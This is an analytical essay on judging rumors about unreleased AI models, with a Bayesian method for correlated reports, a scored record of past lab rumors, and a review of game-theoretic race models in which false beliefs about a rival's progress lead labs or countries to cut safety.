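The strength of several matching reports as evidence depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a rumor of a breakthrough starts with a 5 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. If a news site is three times as likely to report the rumor when it is true as when it is false, its report raises the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14 percent.

A second site then publishes the same claim. If its reporter found a different source with separate knowledge, the likelihood ratio is 3 again, and the odds rise to 9 to 19, or 32 percent. If both sites relied on the same person and the second did no further checking, it would have published the same thing whether the rumor was true or false. Its ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 14 percent. The error grows quickly with the number of reports:

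| Matching reports | If all are independent | If all rest on one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 32% | 14% |
| 3 | 59% | 14% |
| 5 | 93% | 14% |

Many real cases fall between the two columns. For example, the second reporter may have used the same source but also asked one of the source's colleagues whether the account was plausible. If this makes the second report 1.5 times as likely when the rumor is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 19 percent. The ratio for each new report should be calculated given the earlier reports.

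*An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2015) tested whether people make this kind of mistake. Each participant received a private number and estimated the sum of that number and all earlier participants' numbers, after seeing the earlier participants' estimates. When people took turns one at a time, the right answer was the previous person's estimate plus one's own number. Three-quarters of participants did this, and most of the rest counted earlier numbers more than once. The damage was small, with participants earning 76 percent of the maximum, compared with the 71 percent they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

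In another version, four people gave estimates at a time. Each member of the second group could correctly add up the first group's four numbers, so each of their estimates included all four. Anyone in the third group who added up the second group's estimates therefore counted each of the first four numbers four times. Most people didn't subtract the extra copies, so later estimates were far too extreme. Participants would have earned more by ignoring everyone else.

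But in an experiment by Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2018), *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, people took turns stating what they thought a good was worth, and their behavior fitted a model in which people trust their own information too much rather than the double-counting model. The case for serious double counting is therefore stronger when several people speak at once than when they take turns. News about AI laboratories is usually closer to several people speaking at once, since outlets often publish within hours of one another and readers see their reports together.

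When sources are anonymous, it is hard to detect overlap between the sources of different reports. Reuters and The Information reported on Q* on the same night, and readers could not tell whether they shared any sources. Having many sources doesn't remove the problem. Most of the people behind the Axios report of November 2026 could have heard about the tests from the same few colleagues.

People can also agree without copying anyone, because they started from the same clue. Many outsiders guessed that Q* combined Q-learning with A*, and The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, called this the likely explanation. But they were all interpreting the same two-character name and brief description. The newsletter quoted the AI researcher Jim Fan, who said he had never seen so many people fantasize about an algorithm "just from a name, no paper, no stats, no product."

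Denials need the same care. The Algorithmic Bridge cited two journalists against the claim that researchers had warned OpenAI's board in a letter. Alex Heath of The Verge and Casey Newton of Platformer had both reported that the board never received one. Heath and Newton may have spoken to the same person, in which case their reports amount to one piece of evidence.

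## How past rumors turned out and what weight a forecaster can give them

How often rumors about AI laboratories have been right depends on what they claim. In the Q* affair, people were right that the project existed, wrong that it had reached AGI, and almost certainly wrong that it was the main reason for Sam Altman's dismissal. A forecaster therefore needs separate scores for claims about whether a model exists, how capable it is, and why a laboratory made a decision.

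### The 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4

People often treat the number of parameters, or weights, in a model as a rough measure of its power. GPT-3 had 175 billion. In August 2021 the chip startup Cerebras announced a computer cluster that could run a model with 120 trillion. *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* (Knight, 2021), published in Wired, quoted Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman: "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that the model would not be ready for several years. Feldman may have had good access to OpenAI, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, was an investor in Cerebras, but Cerebras also had hardware to sell for models of about that size.

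In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, a writer apologizes for repeating Feldman's figure a month after Feldman gave it. The writer's original article dropped Feldman's word "about" and changed "several years" to "a few years". Altman soon denied the figure at an online meetup, and the writer published a correction in April 2022. But charts comparing the two models spread most widely after ChatGPT came out that November, and two of them drew 5 million views. Futurism reported that Altman called the figure "complete bullshit" in January 2023.

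OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model in March 2023. The news site Semafor, citing eight people familiar with the company's history, reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters. *GPT-4* (Thompson, 2023) quotes that report and gives a figure of 1.76 trillion. Feldman's figure of 100 trillion was therefore probably between 57 and 100 times too high.

### Claims that OpenAI had reached AGI

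On March 27, 2023, siqichen (2023) wrote on Twitter that an unnamed person had said GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to achieve AGI. The post added that people would "hotly debate" whether it had, "which means it will." OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the training date was almost certainly wrong. But the AGI claim could hardly fail by the post's standard, because a debate alone would make it true.

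On September 18, 2023, an anonymous Twitter account called Jimmy Apples claimed that "AGI has been achieved internally." Altman repeated the sentence on Reddit about a week later, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*. His comment came hours after OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to "see, hear and speak", according to Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT boss says he’s created human-level AI, then says he’s ‘just memeing’*. DailyAI reported that Altman then edited the comment to say that he was joking and that OpenAI would not announce AGI in a Reddit comment.

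Some people believed Jimmy Apples because of the account's reputation. *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally* (Jorterder, 2023) called the account "a credible insider". But the claim that OpenAI had achieved AGI was almost certainly false. Five weeks after the joke, Altman told students in Cambridge that AGI needed another breakthrough, and the testimony in Musk's lawsuit contains no sign of a finished AGI. A similar rumor went viral in January 2025, and Altman denied that one too, according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025).

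### Strawberry

The Strawberry rumor had a better source, the July 2024 Reuters report on OpenAI's reasoning project. On August 7, Altman set off new speculation by posting a photo of strawberries with the caption "i love summer in the garden", according to DailyAI's *Why is the AI world ranting on about strawberries?* VentureBeat reported that a mysterious model called "anonymous-chatbot" on a public site for comparing models added to the excitement.

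Hours after the photo, an anonymous account with strawberry emojis in its name posted about "Level 2", the stage after chatbots on OpenAI's scale of progress toward AGI. Altman replied to the post, according to the Marketing AI Institute, which must have made the account look better informed. The account also predicted a release date and hinted that an OpenAI insider ran it. Business Insider reported that the hint was "totally untrue".

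In late August 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model could solve math problems it had never seen and the New York Times word puzzle Connections. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly preparing to launch new ‘Strawberry’ AI model* (2024) also cited an earlier claim that the model scored over 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. OpenAI released the model as o1 on September 12. It reported that o1 scored 94.8 percent on MATH and that the preview version first available to the public scored 85.5 percent. The next day, Willison (2024) quoted OpenAI's Noam Brown confirming the code name Strawberry, which Brown said the company had picked at random.

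The anonymous account was right that Strawberry existed, but anyone who had read Reuters could have said the same.

### The Claude Mythos leak

On March 26, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. One was a draft blog post that described a model called Claude Mythos as the company's most powerful by far and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported "a striking leap" in many test scores.

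The leak was right that Mythos existed and, at least by Anthropic's own tests, right about its strength. It also said Anthropic was releasing the model slowly to give defenders time to fix their software before attackers had such a model. The Decoder found a second reason in the drafts, which said Mythos was "very expensive for us to serve" and needed to become more efficient before general release.

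Less reliable details followed the accurate ones. Neas noted in *Claude Mythos* that unverified claims of 10 trillion parameters were circulating within 48 hours.

### From June to November 2026

Two rumors from June 2026 are harder to score because neither has an established first report. One was that Anthropic had a successor to Mythos that it might keep in-house. That rumor was probably right, because in August the company disclosed an internal "Model 2", which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5".

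Anthropic said that it trains many exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported this explanation alongside Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned AI. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mistakenly gave that risk as the reason for withholding the model.

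The other June rumor was that Google was holding back a model comparable to Mythos. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was public by November 2, when 新智元's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光！* (2026) said it had just regained first place in the world. Neither the release nor the ranking shows that Google had the model in June, that it matched Mythos, or that Google was holding it back rather than finishing it.

新智元, a Chinese AI news outlet, had a mixed record that month. The same article reported that OpenAI was quietly testing GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its coding tool, and OpenAI released that model in November. A day later, 新智元's *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026) announced that Anthropic's Fable 5.5 was close to release. The headline claimed that the model had 14 trillion parameters and would kill off video and image models within six months. Much of the article described demonstrations that people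 on X attributed to the model.

On November 9 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 instead of Fable 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommended it for very hard tasks but thought that for most purposes it would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Fable 5.5 may still be released, so the rumor is unresolved.

新智元 also wrote the iFeng article in which the blogger Chris predicted a huge leap at Anthropic. Chris said Fable 5.2 was already outdated and expected the leap within six months, by late May 2027. The article cited an Axios report as support, but in that report Mills described the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI only as "far more powerful" than the companies' public ones.

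### The record

| Date | Claim | Source and trigger | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2021 | GPT-4 will have about 100 trillion parameters | Feldman, at a hardware launch | Later figures of 1 to 1.76 trillion | Capability: false |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-5 will finish training in December and reach AGI | siqichen, soon after GPT-4's release | GPT-5 came out in August 2025 | Existence by that date: false. Capability: false |
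| Sep 2023 | OpenAI has achieved AGI internally | Jimmy Apples; trigger unclear | No sign of it in later testimony | Capability: false |
| Nov 2023 | Q* is a step toward AGI, or AGI itself, and led to Altman's firing | Reuters and The Information, after the firing | Reasoning models followed; directors cited candor | Existence: true. Capability: partly true. Reason: false |
| Jul–Aug 2024 | OpenAI has a strong reasoning model, Strawberry | Reuters, then Altman's photo | OpenAI released o1 in September | Existence: true. Capability: true |
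| Mar 2026 | Anthropic has a far stronger model, Mythos, and will release it slowly because of cyber risk | Nolan, after a data leak | Anthropic confirmed it and published test results | Existence: true. Capability: true. Reason: partly true |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic has a Mythos successor it may keep in-house | No established first report | Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August | Existence: probably true |
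| Jun 2026 | Google is holding back a model comparable to Mythos | No established first report | Gemini 4 followed, with no proven link | Open |
| Nov 2, 2026 | OpenAI is testing GPT-6.2 Astra | 新智元, from traces in Codex | OpenAI released it that month | Existence: true |
| Nov 3, 2026 | The 14-trillion-parameter Fable 5.5 is nearly out | 新智元, from posts on X | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 | Open |
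| Nov 24, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI have far stronger models that many staff think unsafe to release | Mills, from interviews | Results in mathematics support part of it | Existence: true. Capability: partly true. Reason: open |
| Nov 25, 2026 | New Anthropic models will bring a leap larger than GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Chris, in iFeng's article | Due by late May 2027 | Open |

Claims that a model existed were right more often than claims about capability. Of the ten claims that a model existed, six were true or probably true, one was false and three are unresolved. Of the ten about capability, two were true, two were partly true, three were false and three are unresolved. The false capability claims were about AGI or a parameter count. The true ones described particular abilities and came from a news organization's reporting or the company's own files.

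Outsiders were least reliable about why labs made their decisions. The only explanation that largely held up came from Anthropic's leaked drafts, in which the company described its own plans. Reasons are harder to check than claims about a model, which people can test after its release. A reason may depend on a private conversation, and a decision often has several reasons.

### How far ahead unreleased models have been

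A laboratory has to train and test a model before selling it, so it nearly always has something newer than its public models. Rumors that such a model exists are therefore usually right and give a forecaster little new information. It is more useful to estimate how far the model is ahead of the public ones.

The best measurements are of Mythos. Anthropic scored it on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 153 and Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored about 161. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, which would put Mythos roughly four months ahead of the old trend. But Anthropic used some internal tests, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates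 on the public index put Mythos on trend.

The public soon got most of these abilities. According to the leaked draft, Mythos had finished training by late March. *Behold Mythos!* describes Anthropic's June launch of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model for general use with strict limits.

Anthropic chose to keep a gap in cybersecurity between Mythos 5 and what ordinary users could get. It reported that Mythos 5 scored far above its public model Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing software exploits, though only modestly above Mythos Preview. When Fable 5 detects a cybersecurity request, it passes the request to Opus 4.8, so ordinary users get roughly the older model's ability.

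The disclosed lead was small during the summer, since Model 2 was only somewhat better than Mythos 5. In its later safety report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic still judged that model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Neither rules out a bigger advance in the autumn.

The strongest public evidence of such an advance comes from mathematics. The Riemann proof came from an unreleased research version of Claude, and Mills also reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped generate solutions to hundreds of math problems. These results make it hard to dismiss talk of much stronger internal models as hype.

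They do not measure the gap, however, because the public models had become very strong too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing and took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The Riemann proof shows what the research version could do with a mathematician's help, but not how far Fable 5.2 would have got with the same help. A large lead in mathematics might also be smaller in fields where answers are harder to check and train on.

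### Why the record is a rough guide

The rumors people remember are a biased sample. Suppose 100 rumors circulate and 20 are true. If people remember 80 percent of the true ones, because a release later confirms them, and 10 percent of the false ones, they will remember 16 true rumors and 8 false ones. Two-thirds of the remembered rumors are then true, compared with a fifth of all the rumors. The bias can also favor false rumors. The claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters is famous because it was so wrong.

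Leaving out open claims also makes rumors look more accurate. A release can prove that a model existed, but laboratories rarely announce that they never had one. Six of the seven settled claims about existence (86 percent) were right. If the three open claims turn out to be false, the share drops to 60 percent.

Sometimes only the laboratory could settle a claim. The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique in GPT-6 Astra that may have made the model's reasoning harder to follow. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputed the report and said it had not intended the model to write out less of its reasoning. Outsiders can measure how much reasoning the model writes out, but they have no way to measure what its developers intended.

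Vague claims are a different problem because they cannot be proved wrong. In October 2026, Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better* that Anthropic was preparing a model with better reasoning and intuition. The company released Fable 5.2 three weeks later, but almost any new model would have fitted that description.

A correct prediction may be a lucky guess. Suppose an insider is right 95 percent of the time about whether a laboratory has a stronger unreleased model, and an outsider who always answers yes is right 90 percent of the time. A correct answer is then only weak evidence that someone is an insider, with a likelihood ratio of 1.06. If they instead predict a model's exact name and release month, and the insider is right 60 percent of the time and the outsider 5 percent, one correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of 12.

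Even a run of specific successes means less when many people are guessing. If 1,000 anonymous accounts each make three predictions, each with an even chance of being right, about 125 accounts will get all three right. Some accounts also delete their failures. A commenter on a prediction market noted that Jimmy Apples' AGI post had disappeared, so anyone who read the account later would have missed its most famous mistake.

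### Forecasts and share prices

There is little evidence that these rumors moved forecasts or markets. In 2023, Radlib4 invited people to investigate such claims together and "put probabilities" on them in *Investigating the rumors of OpenAI achieving AGI*. Users of Manifold, a prediction site where people bet play money, put probabilities on the Jimmy Apples claim. In *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025*, they bet on whether it would come out by the end of 2025 that a major laboratory believed it had AGI before October 2023.

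At one point, a play-money bet of 100 moved the price from 30 to 32 percent, and the price later stood at 10 percent. Thirty percent looks far too high in hindsight, but the price reflected more than belief in the rumor. One person was betting on yes partly because some people already considered GPT to be AGI. Another commenter wrote only "Q*", which suggests that at least one user connected the two rumors but doesn't show that the Q* reports moved the price.

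Share prices provide one stronger case. Neas wrote that cybersecurity companies lost billions of dollars in market value within 48 hours of the Mythos leak. Investors may have feared that a model so good at finding flaws would make existing security products less valuable. But Anthropic had confirmed the model by then, so investors were reacting largely to confirmed news. An estimate of the leak's effect would also have to subtract the wider market's decline over the same days. If security shares fell 5 percent while the market fell 3 percent, for example, the leak could explain only about 2 percentage points.

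A price that moves because of a rumor is not a second source for it, unless some of the traders had separate knowledge.

### Weighing the next rumor

A forecaster can deal with a new rumor in five steps:

1. Rewrite it as claims that could fail, with a named ability and a date, and separate existence, capability and reasons.
2. Choose a prior for each claim before considering the source. It should be high for a stronger unreleased model, much lower for an unusually large leap, and low for any single explanation of a decision.
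3. Find the first report, and ask how its source could know and what the source gains. Count reports that copy it as one.
4. Estimate how likely the same report would be if the claim were false, and update by the likelihood ratio.
5. Write down the probability and a date for checking it, and keep the claims that stay open.

Anthropic has said that it trains many models it never releases, so Chris's claim that it has two new ones is almost certainly true and earns him almost no credit. His claim of a leap larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is much more informative. A forecaster who has already taken the Riemann proof into account might give such a leap a 10 percent chance within six months. Bloggers often make such claims before ordinary releases, so the post might be only 1.5 times as likely if the leap is coming as if it isn't. That would raise the forecaster's probability from 10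 to about 14 percent.

If the same claim had come from leaked test results that Anthropic then confirmed, a ratio of 50 might be reasonable, and the probability would rise to about 85 percent. Both ratios are judgments, and forecasters can improve them only by recording their forecasts and checking them against what happened. Over many rumors, claims given a 14 percent probability should come true about one time in seven.

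## How beliefs about a rival's progress change the risks of a race

A laboratory that believes a false rumor about a rival's breakthrough may hurry its next model and test it less. Economists and political scientists study this choice with race models, simplified mathematical games in which each competitor decides how much safety to give up for speed. The competitors are usually unnamed teams or countries, but AI laboratories face a similar choice.

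### When cutting corners helps a team win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

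A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. They did so for three cases, which differ in what the teams know about capabilities. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

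| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In a race between two teams, more knowledge increases the danger, an effect Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by taking risks than a team that knows nothing, which has an even chance of winning and gains little by taking them.

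When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how far the best team leads the second. Call the lead Δ, the enmity e and the leader's safety s. The second team gets (1 − e)s if it loses. To win, it must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ. It has no reason to try as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which means that the leader's safety can be as high as

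s = Δ / e

but no higher. With an enmity of 0.8, a leader who is ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety of 0.5. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.125.

More knowledge sometimes lowers the risk. If enmity is only 0.5 and µ is 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when teams know only their own capability and 67 percent when they know everyone's.

### How much a small lead matters

In the 2013 model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, made room for luck. In their model, two countries compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each country i has a capability x, chooses a safety level s, and has a performance of k = x − s. Its chance of beating country j is

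P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / [e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)].

Here e is the constant, about 2.718, and m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6, and 98 percent when m is 20.

The winner then puts the technology to use, and a disaster follows with a probability of 1 − s. The payoffs are the same as in the 2013 model, with η (eta) as the symbol for enmity, so country i expects

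s_i × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × s_j × P(j wins).

Suppose that a country lowers its safety slightly. It is now more likely to win, and winning is better than losing by s_i − (1 − η)s_j. But if it does win, a disaster is also more likely. These effects balance when

s_i = (1 − η)s_j + 1 / [m × P(j wins)],

unless this comes to more than 1, in which case the country chooses full safety. If the two are equally capable, each wins half the time, and the formula simplifies to s = 2/(ηm). With an enmity of 0.8, they choose full safety when m is 2.5 or less, a safety of 0.5 when m is 5, and only 0.125 when m is 20.

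Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, because everyone knows which steps to take. They expect it to be low when researchers must search widely for something that works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a small lead mattered. By 1942 the range had narrowed considerably.

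AI research probably includes both kinds of race. Training a larger model of a familiar type looks fairly decisive, since a laboratory with more computing power can expect a better result. Finding a new way to make models reason, as OpenAI was trying to do with Q*, is less predictable. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that m is hard to quantify, and none of the race models described here includes an estimate of it for AI.

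### Why public knowledge can help or hurt

Emery-Xu and colleagues studied the same three cases as the 2013 model. They proved that the race is at least as safe when countries don't know anyone's capability, even their own, as when each knows only its own. This result is hard to use as advice because a laboratory can't forget how good its own models are.

When capabilities are private, stronger countries choose more safety because they expect to win anyway. Most of the danger comes from weak countries that take risks and win the race. When capabilities are public, safety depends more on the size of the gap. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, which lets the leader be careful, but those that discover they are close cut safety sharply.

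The decisiveness of the race, m, determines which of these two effects of publicity is larger. When m is high, close rivals have so much to gain from cutting corners that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. As m falls, close rivals quickly become more careful, and public knowledge becomes the safer of the two. With a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, this switch happens at an m of about 6.

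Above that point, the difference in risk between public and private knowledge can still be small. For the same values of µ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49 percent in both cases, compared with 20 percent if nobody knew anything.

### What a false rumor does

These models assume that public information is true. But they can also show what happens when one laboratory believes a falsehood. Suppose laboratory A hears a rumor about an unreleased model at laboratory B. Enmity is 0.8, and the race is decisive, with an m of 20. A chooses the safety level that would be best if the rumor were true. B knows the real gap and doesn't realize that A has it wrong. In the table, "far" means a gap of 1.0, and the percentages are the chances of disaster:

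| What A believes | A really leads by 0.6 | A and B are really level | A really trails by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 37% | 88% | 37% |
| B is level with A | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| B is far ahead | 75% | 87% | 34% |
| B is far behind | 80% | 88% | 34% |

The rumor does the most harm when A is actually in the lead. If A knew the truth, it would choose a safety level of about 0.67, but if it believes that B has caught up, it chooses 0.125. A still wins, as it probably would have anyway, but with a much more dangerous system.

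If A believes that B is far ahead, it chooses a safety level of just 0.25, because it expects to lose and its own safety matters only if it wins. Because A is actually ahead, it then wins almost every time, with a system it never expected to use.

A rumor that B is far behind causes harm in a different way. A relaxes and chooses full safety, which lets B overtake it. B has been cutting corners to keep up, with a safety of about 0.19, and now wins 99 percent of the time. If B found out that A had relaxed, its best choice would be to raise its safety to about 0.36, and the risk would fall from 80 to 44 percent.

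When labs A and B are actually level, rumors hardly matter, because the race is already about as dangerous as it can get. When A is behind, only the rumor that B is level raises the risk. A then thinks it has a good chance of winning and cuts safety further, which gives it a real chance of beating B, the more careful leader. An exaggerated report of B's lead slightly lowers the risk. Similarly, Ding (2026) notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that news of a lead encourages a rival to invest if it can still catch up and discourages it if it can't.

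These effects depend on decisiveness, m. If m were 1, both laboratories would choose full safety whatever they believed about the gap between them, so the rumors would not matter.

A rumor can also change beliefs about decisiveness. Suppose two evenly matched laboratories hear that AI has begun to improve itself so fast that a small lead will soon decide the race. If they come to believe that m is 20 instead of 5, they cut their safety from 0.5 to 0.125, although neither has learned anything about the other's models. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could add to the danger in this way.

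The table assumes that A is certain the rumor is true. A laboratory that took account of the rumor's probability would react much less. If A really leads by 0.6, it should cut its safety to match only if it is about 90 percent sure that B is level. If B really is level, A can expect to gain very little whatever it does, so it does better to plan for the case in which caution helps. A needs less certainty to increase its safety, and should switch to full safety once it is about two-thirds sure that B is far behind. A rumor with a 14 percent chance of being true, which is the forecaster's estimate for the leap predicted by the blogger Chris, should therefore leave A's safety almost unchanged.

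The models also assume that a laboratory either knows the size of the gap or doesn't, but a rumor usually leaves it with a vague fear of being behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when US estimates wrongly put the Soviet Union far ahead in long-range missiles and the US rushed to build its own instead of giving up. They treat this as a race with private information, in which a country that thinks it is weak takes more risks. A rumor that a laboratory is far ahead may therefore discourage rivals only if they are fairly sure that the lead is real and that they can't close it.

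### How a rumor can prevent an agreement to stop

Competitors can also stop racing. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce a model of why stopping is hard.

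In one model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. While either firm continues, a disaster can wipe out both firms' profits at any time. A firm that stops keeps earning money from the technology it has, but earns less as its rival pulls ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh first assume perfect monitoring, so that each firm sees at once when the other stops. They also assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that both firms act in their own interest, each knows that the other does, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Under these assumptions, the race can go no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it thought its rival's technology would stay at its current level. At that point a firm can safely stop first, because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

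If a firm learns late that its rival has stopped, the race can go past the limit. The firm that stops first loses money and remains exposed to disaster until its rival notices. When detection is slow enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium, which makes disaster certain. But in Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, this requires an average delay of more than 15 units of time, although disaster would arrive after one unit on average if the race continued. When detection is fast, the firms go past the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

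Doubts about the rival can do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm may be of a kind that never stops, whatever happens. In the same example, with an average delay of two units, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

- Below about 9 percent, neither firm ever stops.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, both willing firms may stop at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
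- Above 17 percent, racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 percent, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

A rumor of secret training can undermine this trust. Suppose each firm gives the other a 15 percent chance of being willing to stop, and then hears a false rumor that the other has resolved never to pause. If such a rumor is twice as likely to arise about a firm that will never stop as about one that is willing to, each firm's estimate falls to about 8 percent. The firms can then no longer stop together, as they could have before the rumor. These thresholds are low because the example makes disaster very likely, and they would be higher for a less dangerous technology.

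Detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped does not always help firms stop racing. A firm that expects to find out quickly may keep racing until it has proof, and if both firms do this, neither stops. With trust at about 8 percent, the firms can stop together when the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 units, but not when it is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units. Below about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

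### When uncertainty makes a pause easier

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a pause would serve a country's own interests. In their model, two countries each choose whether to pause or to race toward superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything. A country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI. The harm from losing control, C, is measured relative to the value of winning safely, so a C of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good.

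Their measure of technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), affects the chance of winning in the same way as 1/m in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. A larger σ makes a small lead less useful. If the countries are level and the loser gets nothing, their formulas give these results:

| Uncertainty | Both race | Each pauses only if the other does | Both pause in any case |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
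| σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

Moderate uncertainty therefore makes a pause possible at a much lower C. When one country leads, there can also be a range in which it pauses and the other races.

Uncertainty can also keep a false rumor from ending a pause. Suppose two evenly matched countries both put C at 3. When σ is 0.1, each is willing to pause if the other does. But if one hears that its rival is secretly 0.2 ahead, it needs a C of at least 3.6 to keep to the pause, so it races. When σ is 0.2, it needs a C of only 1.6, so it can keep to the pause despite the rumor.

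Roussel and colleagues show that a pause is easier when nobody can be sure who would win. They describe this uncertainty, σ, as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, so someone always builds it. A real chance that nobody could succeed would probably make racing look even less attractive, but their formulas do not test this.

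Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the cost of a catastrophe. In Tan's model, that cost falls on both competitors and cancels out when they decide whether to go first. A worse catastrophe therefore does not deter them, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy a system they expect to do them more harm than good. The disagreement seems to depend on whether holding back makes a catastrophe less likely. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses lowers the risk, so a high C is a reason to pause. A laboratory has much less reason to hold back if it expects its rival to build the same dangerous system anyway, and a rumor that the rival has nearly finished may lead it to expect this.

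### How well the assumptions fit AI laboratories

More than two laboratories are competing, and in these models extra competitors usually increase the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row of the table above. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With a µ of 10, the risk then falls from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams gamble and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

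*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. But a single rumor can have less effect when there are more competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader responds only to the second-best team, so a rumor about the fourth-best laboratory changes nothing unless it places that laboratory near the front.

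The assumption that a race has a single prize fits AI less well, because several laboratories sell competing models at once, and one that releases a new model second can still earn money from it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can push firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments. A rumor of a rival's breakthrough could then be a reason to slow down and watch. The single-prize assumption fits best if AI can soon improve itself so fast that a small lead becomes permanent, which some people at the laboratories expect.

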